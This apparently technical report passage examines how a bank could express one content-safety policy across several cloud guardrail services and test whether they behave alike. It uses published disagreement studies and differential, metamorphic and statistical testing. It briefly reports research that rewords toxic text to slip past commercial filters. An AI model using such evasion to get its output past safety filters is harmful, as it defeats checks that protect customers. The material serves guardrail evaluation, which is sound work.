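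Preda and colleagues tested the memory use and speed of their prototype on three simulated networks. These tests did not measure how often the finished settings enforced the intended policy. An administrator still had to turn the original requirements into formal rules.

In access control, which governs who may use which resources, researchers have proved that a translation preserves every decision. Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016), in *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*, introduce a policy language called FACPL and translate it into logical formulas so that software can analyze the policies. A policy p can return four decisions for a request r: permit, deny, not applicable or error. The translation T produces a formula for each decision d, and the theorem states that

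p returns d for r ⇔ T(p, d) is true for r

for every request r. The proof first shows that the basic parts of a policy translate correctly. It then shows that combining them preserves the result, however deeply the policy nests one rule inside another. The theorem excludes policies that may stop early, before they have evaluated all their parts.

any-guardrail's true-or-false verdict cannot make all four distinctions. When the library can't read PolyGuard's answer, for example, it reports the text as invalid and records the failure in `extra`. An application that reads only the verdict will treat a technical error as a harmful message.

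A correct translator is of little use if the target language can't express the rule. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested this with a prototype that applies policies to AI agents, using 49 published policies for Kubernetes, a system that manages software running in packages called containers. The prototype's first rule language could only compare one field with one value, which was enough for 3 of the 49. Most of the others applied to every item in a list, such as a rule that every container must come from an approved source. After Chernov added "all" and "any", the language could express 28. The remaining 21 needed arithmetic or more general text patterns.

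The prototype initially agreed with the published verdicts in 37 of 42 test cases. All five errors involved exemptions. A policy might forbid containers with special privileges unless they appear on a list of exceptions, but the prototype could not check both conditions for the same container. After Chernov fixed this, the prototype agreed in all 42 cases. The bank's rule on investment advice similarly forbids a subject but makes an exception within it.

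Chernov then tried policies written in Cedar, a language for access permissions, and found a more serious mistake. Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, but Brain API allowed requests by default, so the translated policies would have granted access to everyone not explicitly excluded.

After Chernov corrected the default, the language could express 8 of 35 Cedar conditions. In one example, the prototype agreed with Cedar on 78 of 81 requests, but a program that refused every request would have agreed on 71. The three errors were requests that Cedar allowed and the prototype refused.

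Guardrails can also have opposite defaults. A compiler that copied "investment advice" from Bedrock's denied topics into a NeMo list of allowed topics would permit the topic the bank wanted to forbid.

### Why learned classifiers allow no such proof

Margheri and colleagues could prove their theorem because FACPL defines what each rule means for every possible request. Microsoft describes hate in words, but a trained model determines which texts its filter catches. A compiler couldn't translate that model rule by rule, because it isn't made of smaller rules with defined meanings. Amazon's filter is a different trained model, so nothing guarantees that the two will classify every text the same way, and a single disagreement would disprove exact equivalence.

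Nobody could test every text either, because 26 letters and a space alone allow about 10¹⁴³ different 100-character messages. A comparison test can estimate how often two filters disagree on a particular kind of traffic, but it can't show that they will always agree.

The code around the classifiers is easier to verify because it has to handle only a few possible results. Bedrock's content filters, for example, combine four confidence levels with four strengths. If none, low, medium and high count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, Bedrock's documented rule is

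block if confidence + strength ≥ 4

The bank can test its adapter on all 16 combinations, of which 6 should block, and on every combination of masking, detect mode and timeouts. These tests can show that the adapter handles each result correctly, but not that the classifier's confidence was right.

### Using one provider's guardrail for every model

The bank could avoid most of the translation by using one provider's guardrail with every model, including models on other clouds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a way to do this within Bedrock, by applying one guardrail to every model call across a company's AWS accounts. Teams can add stricter guardrails of their own. The central guardrail can't include Automated Reasoning checks, and AWS charges for each guardrail it enforces.

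This automatic enforcement covers only calls to models on Bedrock. For Gemini on Google Cloud or an OpenAI model on Azure, the bank's own code or a gateway has to send the prompt and the response to Bedrock Guardrails. If a programmer leaves out a call to Guardrails, AWS can't enforce that check.

Central control also carries risks. AWS warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier leaves the safeguards unenforced and prevents the affected accounts from using Bedrock's models. Administrators can exclude models from enforcement, so the bank should check the list of exclusions whenever it adopts a new model. When several guardrails apply to the same call, Bedrock's results show whether each came from the request, the account or the organization. An adapter should record this, or a team may spend hours adjusting its own guardrail to fix a block that the central one caused.

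A guardrail on another cloud also makes answers slower. If a trip to Bedrock and back takes n milliseconds and a check takes c, checking the prompt and then the response adds

2 × (n + c)

milliseconds. The application can hide much of the first delay by starting the model while Bedrock checks the prompt. It then has to discard the model's work, and may still have to pay for it, whenever the prompt fails. Bedrock reports its own processing time, so the bank can subtract that from the total to estimate how much the network adds.

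The guardrail must also be available in a region where the bank may process its data. The Standard tier of Bedrock's grounding check, for example, was not available in London in November 2026. A bank that had to keep British customers' data in the UK could not use that tier for those customers, whichever cloud ran the main model.

Relying on one provider also means its failures affect every application. If Bedrock Guardrails were unavailable 0.1% of the time, rule five would stop all the bank's assistants for almost nine hours a year. A backup with the same failure rate would reduce this to about half a minute if the two services failed independently. But the bank would again have to translate its policy between two providers.

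Errors would also be the same everywhere, and an automatic update that made a filter worse would affect every application at once. Customers could still get different answers from different models, because Gemini's fixed filters and each model's own refusals would remain.

A bank that runs most of its models on Bedrock and may legally send its other traffic there is probably better off with one guardrail, because it would need to maintain only one set of thresholds and topics. A bank that cannot tolerate several hours without its assistants needs a second provider anyway. It would do better to translate the policy for both providers and send real traffic through each, so that it finds the differences before it has to depend on the backup.

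## How much do providers disagree about the same text?

If the bank translates its policy for two providers, their filters will still reach different verdicts on some messages. A disagreement can have three causes:

- *Different policies:* one provider's definition of hate covers insults to individuals, and the other's does not.
- *Different thresholds:* both classifiers find a message mildly suspicious, but only one filter blocks at that level.
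- *Different errors:* a classifier misjudges a message under its own provider's definition.

The bank can often resolve a policy difference by choosing other categories or writing its own rule, and a threshold difference by changing a setting. It cannot correct a vendor's classifier. Several research teams have sent identical text to competing services, but most of their studies cannot separate these three causes of disagreement.

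### Five commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent four English datasets to five moderation services, using more than five million queries. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API, Google's Natural Language API and Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They measured error rates in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated the tests that summer. They didn't test Bedrock Guardrails or Azure AI Content Safety, so the bank can't get error rates for those two products from this study.

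The table shows results for two of the datasets. Civil Comments contains long, mostly explicit comments. ToxiGen consists partly of machine-generated text that expresses hate indirectly. One example ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. The AUC is the chance that a service scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

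| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | False negatives | AUC | ToxiGen: false positives | False negatives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 97.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 79.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 67.4% | 39.1% | 35.5% | 65.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 86.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% or 53.8% | 87.2% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 81.7% | 16.4% | 63.9% | 67.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 97.2% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

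OpenAI has two false negative rates for ToxiGen because the paper's numbers conflict. The paper reports 33.2%, but its accuracy of 70.3% implies 53.8%, since half the dataset is hateful.

Hartmann and colleagues report each service's error rates but not how often two services disagreed. The error rates give a minimum and maximum for that disagreement. On Civil Comments, Google flagged 58.4% of the permitted comments and Perspective flagged 3.3%, so they disagreed on at least 55.1% of them. They also disagreed on at least 19.1% of the hateful comments. Half the dataset is hateful, so they disagreed on at least 37% of all comments. For Amazon and Perspective, the same calculation gives a minimum of 8.5% of all comments and a maximum of 19.9%, which assumes they never made a mistake on the same comment.

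Amazon and Perspective ranked these comments almost equally well, so much of the difference in their error rates could come from thresholds.

Google's service could not match Amazon's error rates on this dataset at any threshold. To do so, it would have to score 92.5% of permitted comments below the threshold and 91.9% of hateful ones above it. It would then score the hateful comment higher in at least 0.925 × 0.919 = 85% of pairs of one hateful and one permitted comment. Its AUC, which is the share of such pairs it ranks correctly, is 67.4%.

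An "error" here is a disagreement with the dataset's labels, which also follow a policy. Jigsaw published both Perspective and the Civil Comments dataset. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments but 70.2% on HateXplain, a set of short, explicit posts. Two of the researchers also reviewed about 2,000 errors by hand. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of the false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

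### Similar averages, different groups

On ToxiGen, Google's and Microsoft's services had nearly the same AUC overall, but their results for particular groups differed widely. For each group, Hartmann and colleagues mixed texts about that group with an equal number from the whole dataset. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Texts | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 65% | 67% | 87% |
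| People with disabilities | 41% | 68% | 93% |
| Jewish people | 49% | 64% | 86% |
| Asian people | 75% | 65% | 86% |
| Latinx people | 73% | 57% | 86% |

A company that moved from Microsoft's service to Google's would have seen little change in average performance, but it would have done better on text about Asian and Latinx people and much worse on text about Jewish people and people with disabilities. In a sample of 200 hateful and 200 permitted texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the permitted texts.

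The researchers also swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing a majority group's name with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. In a harmless sentence, such an increase is an error, because no sensible policy would explain it and thresholds don't affect scores. The services also often missed indirect hate when it avoided familiar group names or contained pleasant words such as "lucky" or "health".

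### Seven systems with no shared definition of hate

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million English sentences, most of them hateful, from templates. They attached the same phrases to 125 groups, changing only the target, and scored the sentences with OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective API and four general language models from 2024. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

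OpenAI's and Mistral's services also return a yes-or-no verdict, so Fasching and Lelkes could infer their thresholds, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral. If a text scored 0.5 on both, only OpenAI's service would classify it as hate. Thresholds explain little of the difference between providers in the next table, because it compares average scores.

| Sentences | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
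| Hateful, about Christians | 0.814 | 0.970 |
| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.417 | 0.943 |
| Positive, about white nationalists | 0.02 | Above 0.99 |
| Positive, about Ku Klux Klan members | 0.03 | Above 0.99 |

OpenAI's lower score for "woke people" may reflect a policy that protects religions but not political groups. The last two rows are harder to judge. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for positive sentences as false positives, but a company could reasonably forbid praise of the Ku Klux Klan.

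The systems also scored friendly sentences that contained a slur differently, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur targeted Black people, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave 0.018 to 0.142. Either result could be correct, depending on whether the policy forbids the word or the attitude. The researchers deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate, so their data cannot show whether the scores differed because the systems applied different policies or because some made errors.

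### Guard models with different lists of harms

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three open guard models of the same size on about 308,000 English sentences from the web. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
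| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |

Simple percent agreement would make the guards look much more consistent than kappa does. Suppose two guards each flag 10% of sentences. At a kappa of 0.30, they would agree on 87% of all sentences, mostly ones that neither flagged, but each would flag only 37% of what the other flagged.

Different policies probably explain part of the gap. Stranisci and colleagues examined the sentences that four older filters had all let through. On these, 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics accounted for 23% of its verdicts. The researchers also counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, which works like a strict threshold. A bank could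 treat that label differently.

All three models flagged sentences that mention transgender people more often than those that mention cisgender people. The rates were 38.1% versus 21.5% for Llama Guard, 48.1% versus 33.0% for MD-Judge and 68.3% versus 43.6% for Qwen3Guard. The sample included only sentences that at least one older filter had flagged, so rates on ordinary text would be lower. The sentences about the two groups also differed in content, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the word swaps by Hartmann and colleagues.

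Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences to decide which to remove from a model's training data, and they would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged. That is a different question from whether a bank's assistant should write such sentences.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, are also hard to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared several models' verdicts with human labels and found kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Llama Guard 3 assigned largely the same harm categories to reclaimed and insulting uses.

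### Changing the language

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on matching texts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Its score, out of 100, summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. Scores on prompts were on average 5.4 to 6.1 points lower outside English, and were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

That average also conceals large differences between models. On prompts that native speakers wrote about local culture, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's Llama Guard 4 were close in English but far apart in the other languages:

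| Model | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 97.2 | 95.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6 | 84.7 |

The score covers all thresholds, so no single threshold is responsible for this gap. In some cases, though, annotators disagreed about the correct answer. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not, so Tasawong and colleagues added a "sensitive" label for texts without a clear majority. They counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. A bank in Thailand would have to decide in its own policy how to treat such texts.

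Mozilla.ai, which makes the any-guardrail library and so has an interest in the subject, wrote guardrail policies in English and Farsi for chatbots that advise refugees. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports that guardrails often scored identical policies differently in the two languages, but doesn't give the size of the difference.

At a conference session in June 2026, 35 participants compared AI judges with and without tools such as web search, and 90% of the verdicts agreed. Pakzad describes one answer that passed without tools but was rated "borderline" when a judge with tools found a factual error. The participants chose their own cases, so the 90% is not an estimate of how often two providers would agree.

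### Benchmarks that count both kinds of error

In 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation API. They also tested a guardrail sold by their employer, Enkrypt AI. The table shows F1 scores on three of their datasets, two of harmless text and one of harmful text.

| Guardrail | Harmless but alarming prompts (PHTest) | Harmless general prompts (Awesome) | Harmful prompts (SAGE) |
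|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 |
| OpenAI | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.835 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 |

Azure caught about 0.5% of the harmful prompts, while Bedrock caught 86% but also blocked 94% of the harmless general prompts. These rates are calculated from F1 scores. If every text in a dataset has the same correct label, a guardrail that labels a share r of them correctly has an F1 score of 2r / (1 + r).

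Settings could explain much of this disagreement. Many prompts in the Awesome collection tell a model to play a role, which Bedrock's prompt-attack filter might wrongly flag as an attack. Harmful prompts about fraud and many other crimes fall outside Azure's four categories. Kumar and colleagues do not say which filters they turned on or at what strength. They also say they checked a model's answers, but their instructions to the AI judges refer to users' queries. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how Bedrock and Azure would compare once the bank had configured both.

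Open guard models show the same trade-off. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that some blocked a lot of safe content while others let unsafe content through. PolyGuard-8B was among the few with a good balance on prompts, missing 9.58% of unsafe ones and blocking 9.11% of safe ones.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), dedicated guards gave fewer false positives than general-purpose models but could miss more harm outside their documented coverage. A low false positive rate can therefore be misleading. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model with few false positives, allowed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which two others flagged.

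*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, October 2026) compared Red Hat's guardrails with Jev decision models on safety, cost and speed. Red Hat published the comparison, so it too has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Has anyone given several providers the same policy?

None of these studies translated one written policy into the settings of several cloud guardrails and compared the results. The closest is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often failed to flag insults and profanity that the policy defines as rude, while Llama 4, a general model also from Meta, flagged them correctly. Both models received the same policy, so the gap comes from how they applied it, as with the image guards that Song and colleagues tested.

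Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the policy. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* tested two small models under seven definitions of hate speech, taken from platform rules, laws and theory. Their overall performance stayed fairly stable, but they made different mistakes under different definitions. Some mistakes appeared under all seven, which suggests that better wording would not have fixed them.

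| Study | Same written policy? | Causes it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | No | Thresholds from poor ranking; some clear errors |
| Fasching and Lelkes | No | Thresholds from scores, for two services |
| Stranisci and colleagues | No | Policy, in part, through the categories flagged |
| Tasawong and colleagues | No | Thresholds from poor ranking |
| Kuamr and colleagues | Not for the cloud services | None |
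| *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* | Yes | Policy from the way a model applies it |
| *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* | Yes, seven in turn | Policy from persistent errors |

### What the bank should add to its first rule

The bank's first rule forbids "hateful or violent text of moderate seriousness and above". The disagreements between providers point to questions that this wording leaves open:

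- Does a slur count in a friendly sentence, or when customers use it about themselves?
- Is praise for a violent or racist group hateful?
- Can a political group be a target of hate, or only groups defined by traits such as religion or race?

Without answers, reviewers can't tell whether a provider has made a mistake or followed a different policy.

Even a complete specification won't prevent a classifier from reacting to the wrong words. A customer might write, "I'm gay and my partner is deaf. Can we open a joint account?" If the bank's main filter allows this message and its backup blocks it, an outage of the main filter would block customers who had done nothing wrong, and some groups more than others. The bank should therefore set error limits for each group and language as well as overall.

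If the bank blocked whatever either provider flags, it would catch more hate than with one provider, but it would still miss many hateful texts. On ToxiGen, Amazon missed 51.9% of hateful texts and Perspective missed 75.4%. These shares add up to 127.3%, so at least 27.3% of the hateful texts must have got past both services. The bank would also block every permitted message that either service flagged by mistake.

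## How can one test whether two backends behave alike?

Published disagreement rates come from other policies and other texts, so the bank has to measure its own. It first has to decide what "alike" means, because two backends can match at four levels:

- *Settings:* both configurations contain every rule in the specification.
- *Decisions:* both backends take the same action on the same text, which is behavioral equivalence.
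- *Error rates:* judged against human labels, both miss forbidden texts and block permitted ones equally often.
- *Results for the user:* customers get the same help and protection, even if the guardrails work differently.

Two backends can have the same error rates and still make different decisions. *HAPI* (2022), a collection of results from commercial machine-learning services, shows how this can happen with two versions of one service. About 10% of the verdicts that Amazon's sentiment service gave on a set of film reviews changed between test years, but its accuracy moved by only about 1% because the new mistakes and the new correct answers nearly canceled out.

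Backends with matching decisions can still give customers different results, since Bedrock sends a preset message when it blocks an answer and Gemini doesn't.

| Rule | What should match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hate and violence | Decisions on clear cases, error rates on the rest | Careful reviewers disagree about borderline texts |
| 2. Investment advice | Decisions on the examples in the specification, error rates on the rest | The bank can settle particular questions in advance |
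| 3. Account numbers | Decisions | The numbers follow a fixed pattern |
| 3. Names | Error rates | No detector finds every name |
| 4. Supported claims | Results for the user | One backend may block an answer that another corrects |
| 5. Failed checks | Decisions, without exception | The bank's own code controls them |

Matching settings are not enough to show that two backends behave alike on any of these rules. The bank should still check the settings first, because this takes little effort and can reveal a missing rule without any test messages.

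### Sending the same message to both backends

Differential testing gives the same input to comparable programs and examines the cases where their outputs differ. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at DIGITAL and Compaq. The method helps with the test oracle problem, which is the difficulty of telling correct behavior from incorrect behavior for a given input (Barr, Harman and colleagues, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*). Nobody can work out the right output of a million random programs by hand, but a computer can easily check whether each program prints the same result when built with two different compilers.

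For guardrails, the procedure is:

1. Send each message to both backends with the same context.
2. Convert each result into an action: allow, block, mask, log or "check failed".
3. Count the messages on which the actions match and set them aside.
4. Have a person examine the others and record the cause of each disagreement.

McKeeman warns that two compilers can produce different results and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. The bank's specification likewise leaves choices to the backend wherever it uses a phrase such as "moderate seriousness". When two backends disagree about a text because of such a phrase, it may be enough to clarify the specification without changing either backend.

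The test inputs need as much thought as the comparison. McKeeman graded test programs on seven levels, from random characters to programs that resemble real ones, and found that random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage. Questions about opening hours are about as uninformative for a guardrail, since both backends will allow nearly all of them. The tests should also vary settings, such as Bedrock's tier or whether the application streams its answers. McKeeman's first test with randomly generated compiler options revealed a compiler that could not compile its own header files.

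McKeeman also shortened each failing test before anyone studied it. Suppose Bedrock blocks an eight-sentence complaint that Foundry allows. The bank can delete one sentence at a time, as long as the two backends still disagree. If only "These fees are killing me" remains, that sentence is probably the cause.

Differential testing cannot find a mistake that both backends make, such as a veiled threat that neither one catches.

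### Changing a message in ways that should not matter

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, needs only one backend. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none, and checks whether the output matches that expectation. This also avoids the oracle problem, because the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. For example, reviewers may disagree about whether a complaint is abusive, but the verdict should be the same whether the customer wrote "cannot" or "can't".

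*MTTM* (2023) applied the method to commercial text filters from Google, Baidu and Huawei. It altered toxic text in ways that kept it toxic but made it more likely to get past a filter. These changes exposed errors in up to 83.9% of tests on Google's filter, 51% on Baidu's and 82.5% on Huawei's. The rates are maximums, and the filters are several years old, so the results don't predict how today's products would perform. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) later extended the method to images, and *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) extended it to speech.

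Ordinary rewording can change a verdict too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on paraphrases of chatbot answers. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and classified it as safe, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", 0.41 and classified it as unsafe. The next table shows how often at least one paraphrase reversed a model's verdict, with columns grouping the original answers by the score the model gave them.

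| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

The "confidently unsafe" group probably contained few answers, since the figures are round numbers such as 50% and 60%. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some paraphrases probably changed it. The pattern still matters to the bank because rewording often led these models to clear answers they had confidently rated unsafe, but hardly ever led them to flag answers they had confidently rated safe.

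Stable verdicts can still be wrong. A guardrail that allowed every message would pass any test that only required stable verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos retrained the models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, verdicts changed less often, but the models also rated everything as safer and became less accurate.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) counts verdict changes that correct an error separately from those that introduce one. It tests the effect of adding retrieved documents to the text under review, which the bank's assistant does whenever it looks up a fee.

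The bank could use these changes on both backends:

| Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Reword a question about savings interest | None |
| Translate a threat into Polish | None |
| Attach the current price list to a harmless question | None |
| Replace one valid IBAN with another | The backend masks the new number too |
| Replace Jonas Keller's name with the customer's own | The name becomes visible |

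The replacement IBAN needs correct check digits, or a detector could rightly ignore it. The last change tests the bank's own code for recognizing the customer.

### A test set for the bank's policy

| Part | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case | A threat to kill a branch employee | Block |
| Near-boundary pair | An answer that lists the risks of the bank's bond fund; the same answer plus "so it would suit you" | Allow; block |
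| Permitted exception | An explanation of how the savings plan pays interest | Allow |
| Other languages | The same pair in German and Polish | Allow; block |
| Several turns | "Would that one suit me?" after a discussion of a fund | No personal advice |
| Service failure | A check that times out | Refuse |

The two texts in a near-boundary pair differ by a few words that change the correct result. A backend that allows both or blocks both is not applying the rule, even if it does well on clear cases.

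Native speakers should write or check the texts in other languages, because a translation can soften an insult. Polish should have extra cases, because it is missing from both Microsoft's list and the tested languages in Google Cloud's release notes for Model Armor. According to those notes, Model Armor used to skip a text if the language declared by the application differed from the one it detected, but since February 2026 it has used the declared language. The bank should therefore include a German message declared as English.

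For cases with several turns, the test software has to send the conversation exactly as the application would. According to Microsoft's description of its chat interface, Foundry checks only the latest user message for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A test that pasted the whole conversation into one message would make Foundry check earlier turns that it doesn't check in real use.

To test checks on responses, the bank should save the model's answers and send the same saved text to each backend. Otherwise, each cloud's model writes a new answer every time, and the comparison mixes differences between models with differences between guardrails. *Updates to content filtering?* (Donoher, 2025), a customer's post on Microsoft's support forum, reported that Azure's filter blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time for suspected self-harm. It isn't clear whether the filter was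 reacting to the prompt or to the model's answers, which could have changed between runs.

The bank should also send each saved text to the same backend several times. If a backend's verdict changes between runs on 2% of texts, some of the differences between the two backends are noise.

A test can easily mistake a service failure for a clean result. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the maker of a testing tool, warns that Google's model platform can skip Model Armor when the service is unavailable and answer anyway. A normal answer therefore doesn't prove that any check ran. Promptfoo advises treating a failed, partial or skipped check as undetermined, not as clean. Very long messages belong in these tests too, because since 2025 Model Armor has returned "SKIP_DETECTION" if a text exceeds a filter's length limit, unless a filter other than the one for sensitive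 data has already found something. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says that a failed check returns an error in place of the scores. Code that looks only for high scores could treat that error as permission to continue.

### Who decides what the correct answer is

People must determine the correct results by applying the bank's specification. At least two reviewers should label each text separately, recording the correct action and the rule behind it. A third person can resolve their disagreements. The bank should leave ambiguous texts out of the error rates until it has settled them in the specification.

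How often the reviewers agree with each other is a baseline for judging the backends. If two trained employees agree on only 90% of the near-boundary texts, a backend that matches the final labels 90% of the time performs about as well as they do.

If testers skip this work and treat the current provider's decisions as correct, perhaps because customers rarely complain about them, that provider will have an error rate of zero by definition. The test will then record a false positive whenever the new backend catches a threat that the old one missed.

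### 1,000 messages, 80 different decisions

Suppose the bank sends 1,000 messages to backends A and B, and each blocks 100:

| | B blocks | B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A allows | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two backends made different decisions on 80 messages, and each let through 40% of the messages the other blocked. A dashboard with only block rates would not show this disagreement, because both backends blocked 10% of messages.

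They agreed on 920 messages, or 92%, but most of that agreement would occur even if they blocked messages at random. Two backends that each block 10% would by chance both block 1% of messages and both allow 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18% they achieve:

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Kappa depends on the mix of messages. If each backend had blocked 500 messages and they had still disagreed on 80, kappa would be 0.84. The score also depends on how one defines chance agreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses Gwet's AC1, which would put chance agreement at 18% for the bank's actual counts and give a score of 0.90. A vendor could describe the same 80 disagreements as moderate or excellent agreement by choosing the statistic, so the bank should always report the four counts as well.

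McNemar's test compares the number of messages that only A blocked, b, with the number that only B blocked, c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 40)² / 80 = 0

The test provides no evidence that one backend blocks more than the other. The result would be the same if they disagreed on 800 messages, as long as the disagreements were evenly split. The bank can therefore use the test to check whether one backend is stricter, but not whether the two make the same decisions.

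Even as a test of strictness, it can miss a real difference when the sample is small. Suppose the bank sends only 100 messages, and A alone blocks six while B alone blocks two. An exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.29, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. But A's block rate in this sample was four percentage points higher than B's, and the true gap could plausibly be more than eight points.

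### Testing for sameness with a margin

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the backends are the same and looks for evidence against it. With few messages, it rarely finds any, so a bank that wanted to pass could simply test less. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the backends differ too much, and the data have to show otherwise:

1. Before the test, choose the largest difference that the bank would accept.
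2. Measure the difference and calculate its 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to a 5% risk of error at each end.
3. Call the backends equivalent only if the whole interval is inside the margin.

With a margin of two percentage points, the sample of 1,000 messages passes. The difference in block rates is zero, and the interval runs from about −1.5 to +1.5 points. The sample of 100 fails because its interval, from about −0.6 to +8.6 points, extends beyond the margin.

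That result covers only block rates. If the bank requires the same decision on at least 99% of messages, A and B fail because they disagreed on 8% of the sample. The true disagreement rate could be as high as about 9.5%.

### How many messages are enough?

Suppose a smaller test of 300 random messages finds no disagreement at all. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

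p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be about 1%. For a bank with 100,000 messages a day, that is up to 1,000 different decisions daily. A quick rule is that zero disagreements in n messages allows a rate of about 3/n. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 messages without a disagreement.

Each disagreement in the sample raises the number of messages needed to show that the rate is below 1%:

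| Disagreements found | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

These numbers assume that the bank draws the messages independently and at random from the traffic it cares about. Three hundred paraphrases of ten messages provide much less information than 300 separate messages. Random traffic also contains few forbidden messages. If 1% break a rule, a sample of 300 includes about three, and the bank learns almost nothing about how the backends treat threats. The bank therefore needs a separate sample for each important rule.

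### Which disagreements matter

Reviewers can compare the error rates of A and B by labeling only the 80 messages on which the backends disagreed. The backends made the same decision on the other 920, so those messages add equally to both error counts. Suppose reviewers decide that 10 of the 40 messages blocked only by A should have been blocked, as should 30 of the 40 blocked only by B. Among these 80 messages, A wrongly blocked 30 and missed 30, while B wrongly blocked 10 and missed 10. B therefore made 40 fewer errors than A. If the bank had treated A's decisions as correct, it would have counted all 80 disagreements as errors by B.

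The shortcut shows which backend is better, but not whether either is good enough. To find that out, reviewers also have to label a random sample of the messages the backends agreed on.

A single total can hide large differences between rules. Suppose half of the 80 disagreements concern hate and half concern violence:

| Rule | Only A blocked | Only B blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 35 | 5 |
| Violence | 5 | 35 |
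| Total | 40 | 40 |

McNemar's test shows no significant difference between A and B in the total. In each row, though, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than twice in a million tests. A is stricter on hate and B is stricter on violence, and the bank can probably bring them closer by changing one threshold for each.

Provider-wide accuracy figures hide the same kind of variation. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score that summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. The scores range from 0.637 out of 1 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so the figures exaggerate some differences in quality. Even so, a bank that cares mainly about threats shouldn't rely on an average that includes sexual content.

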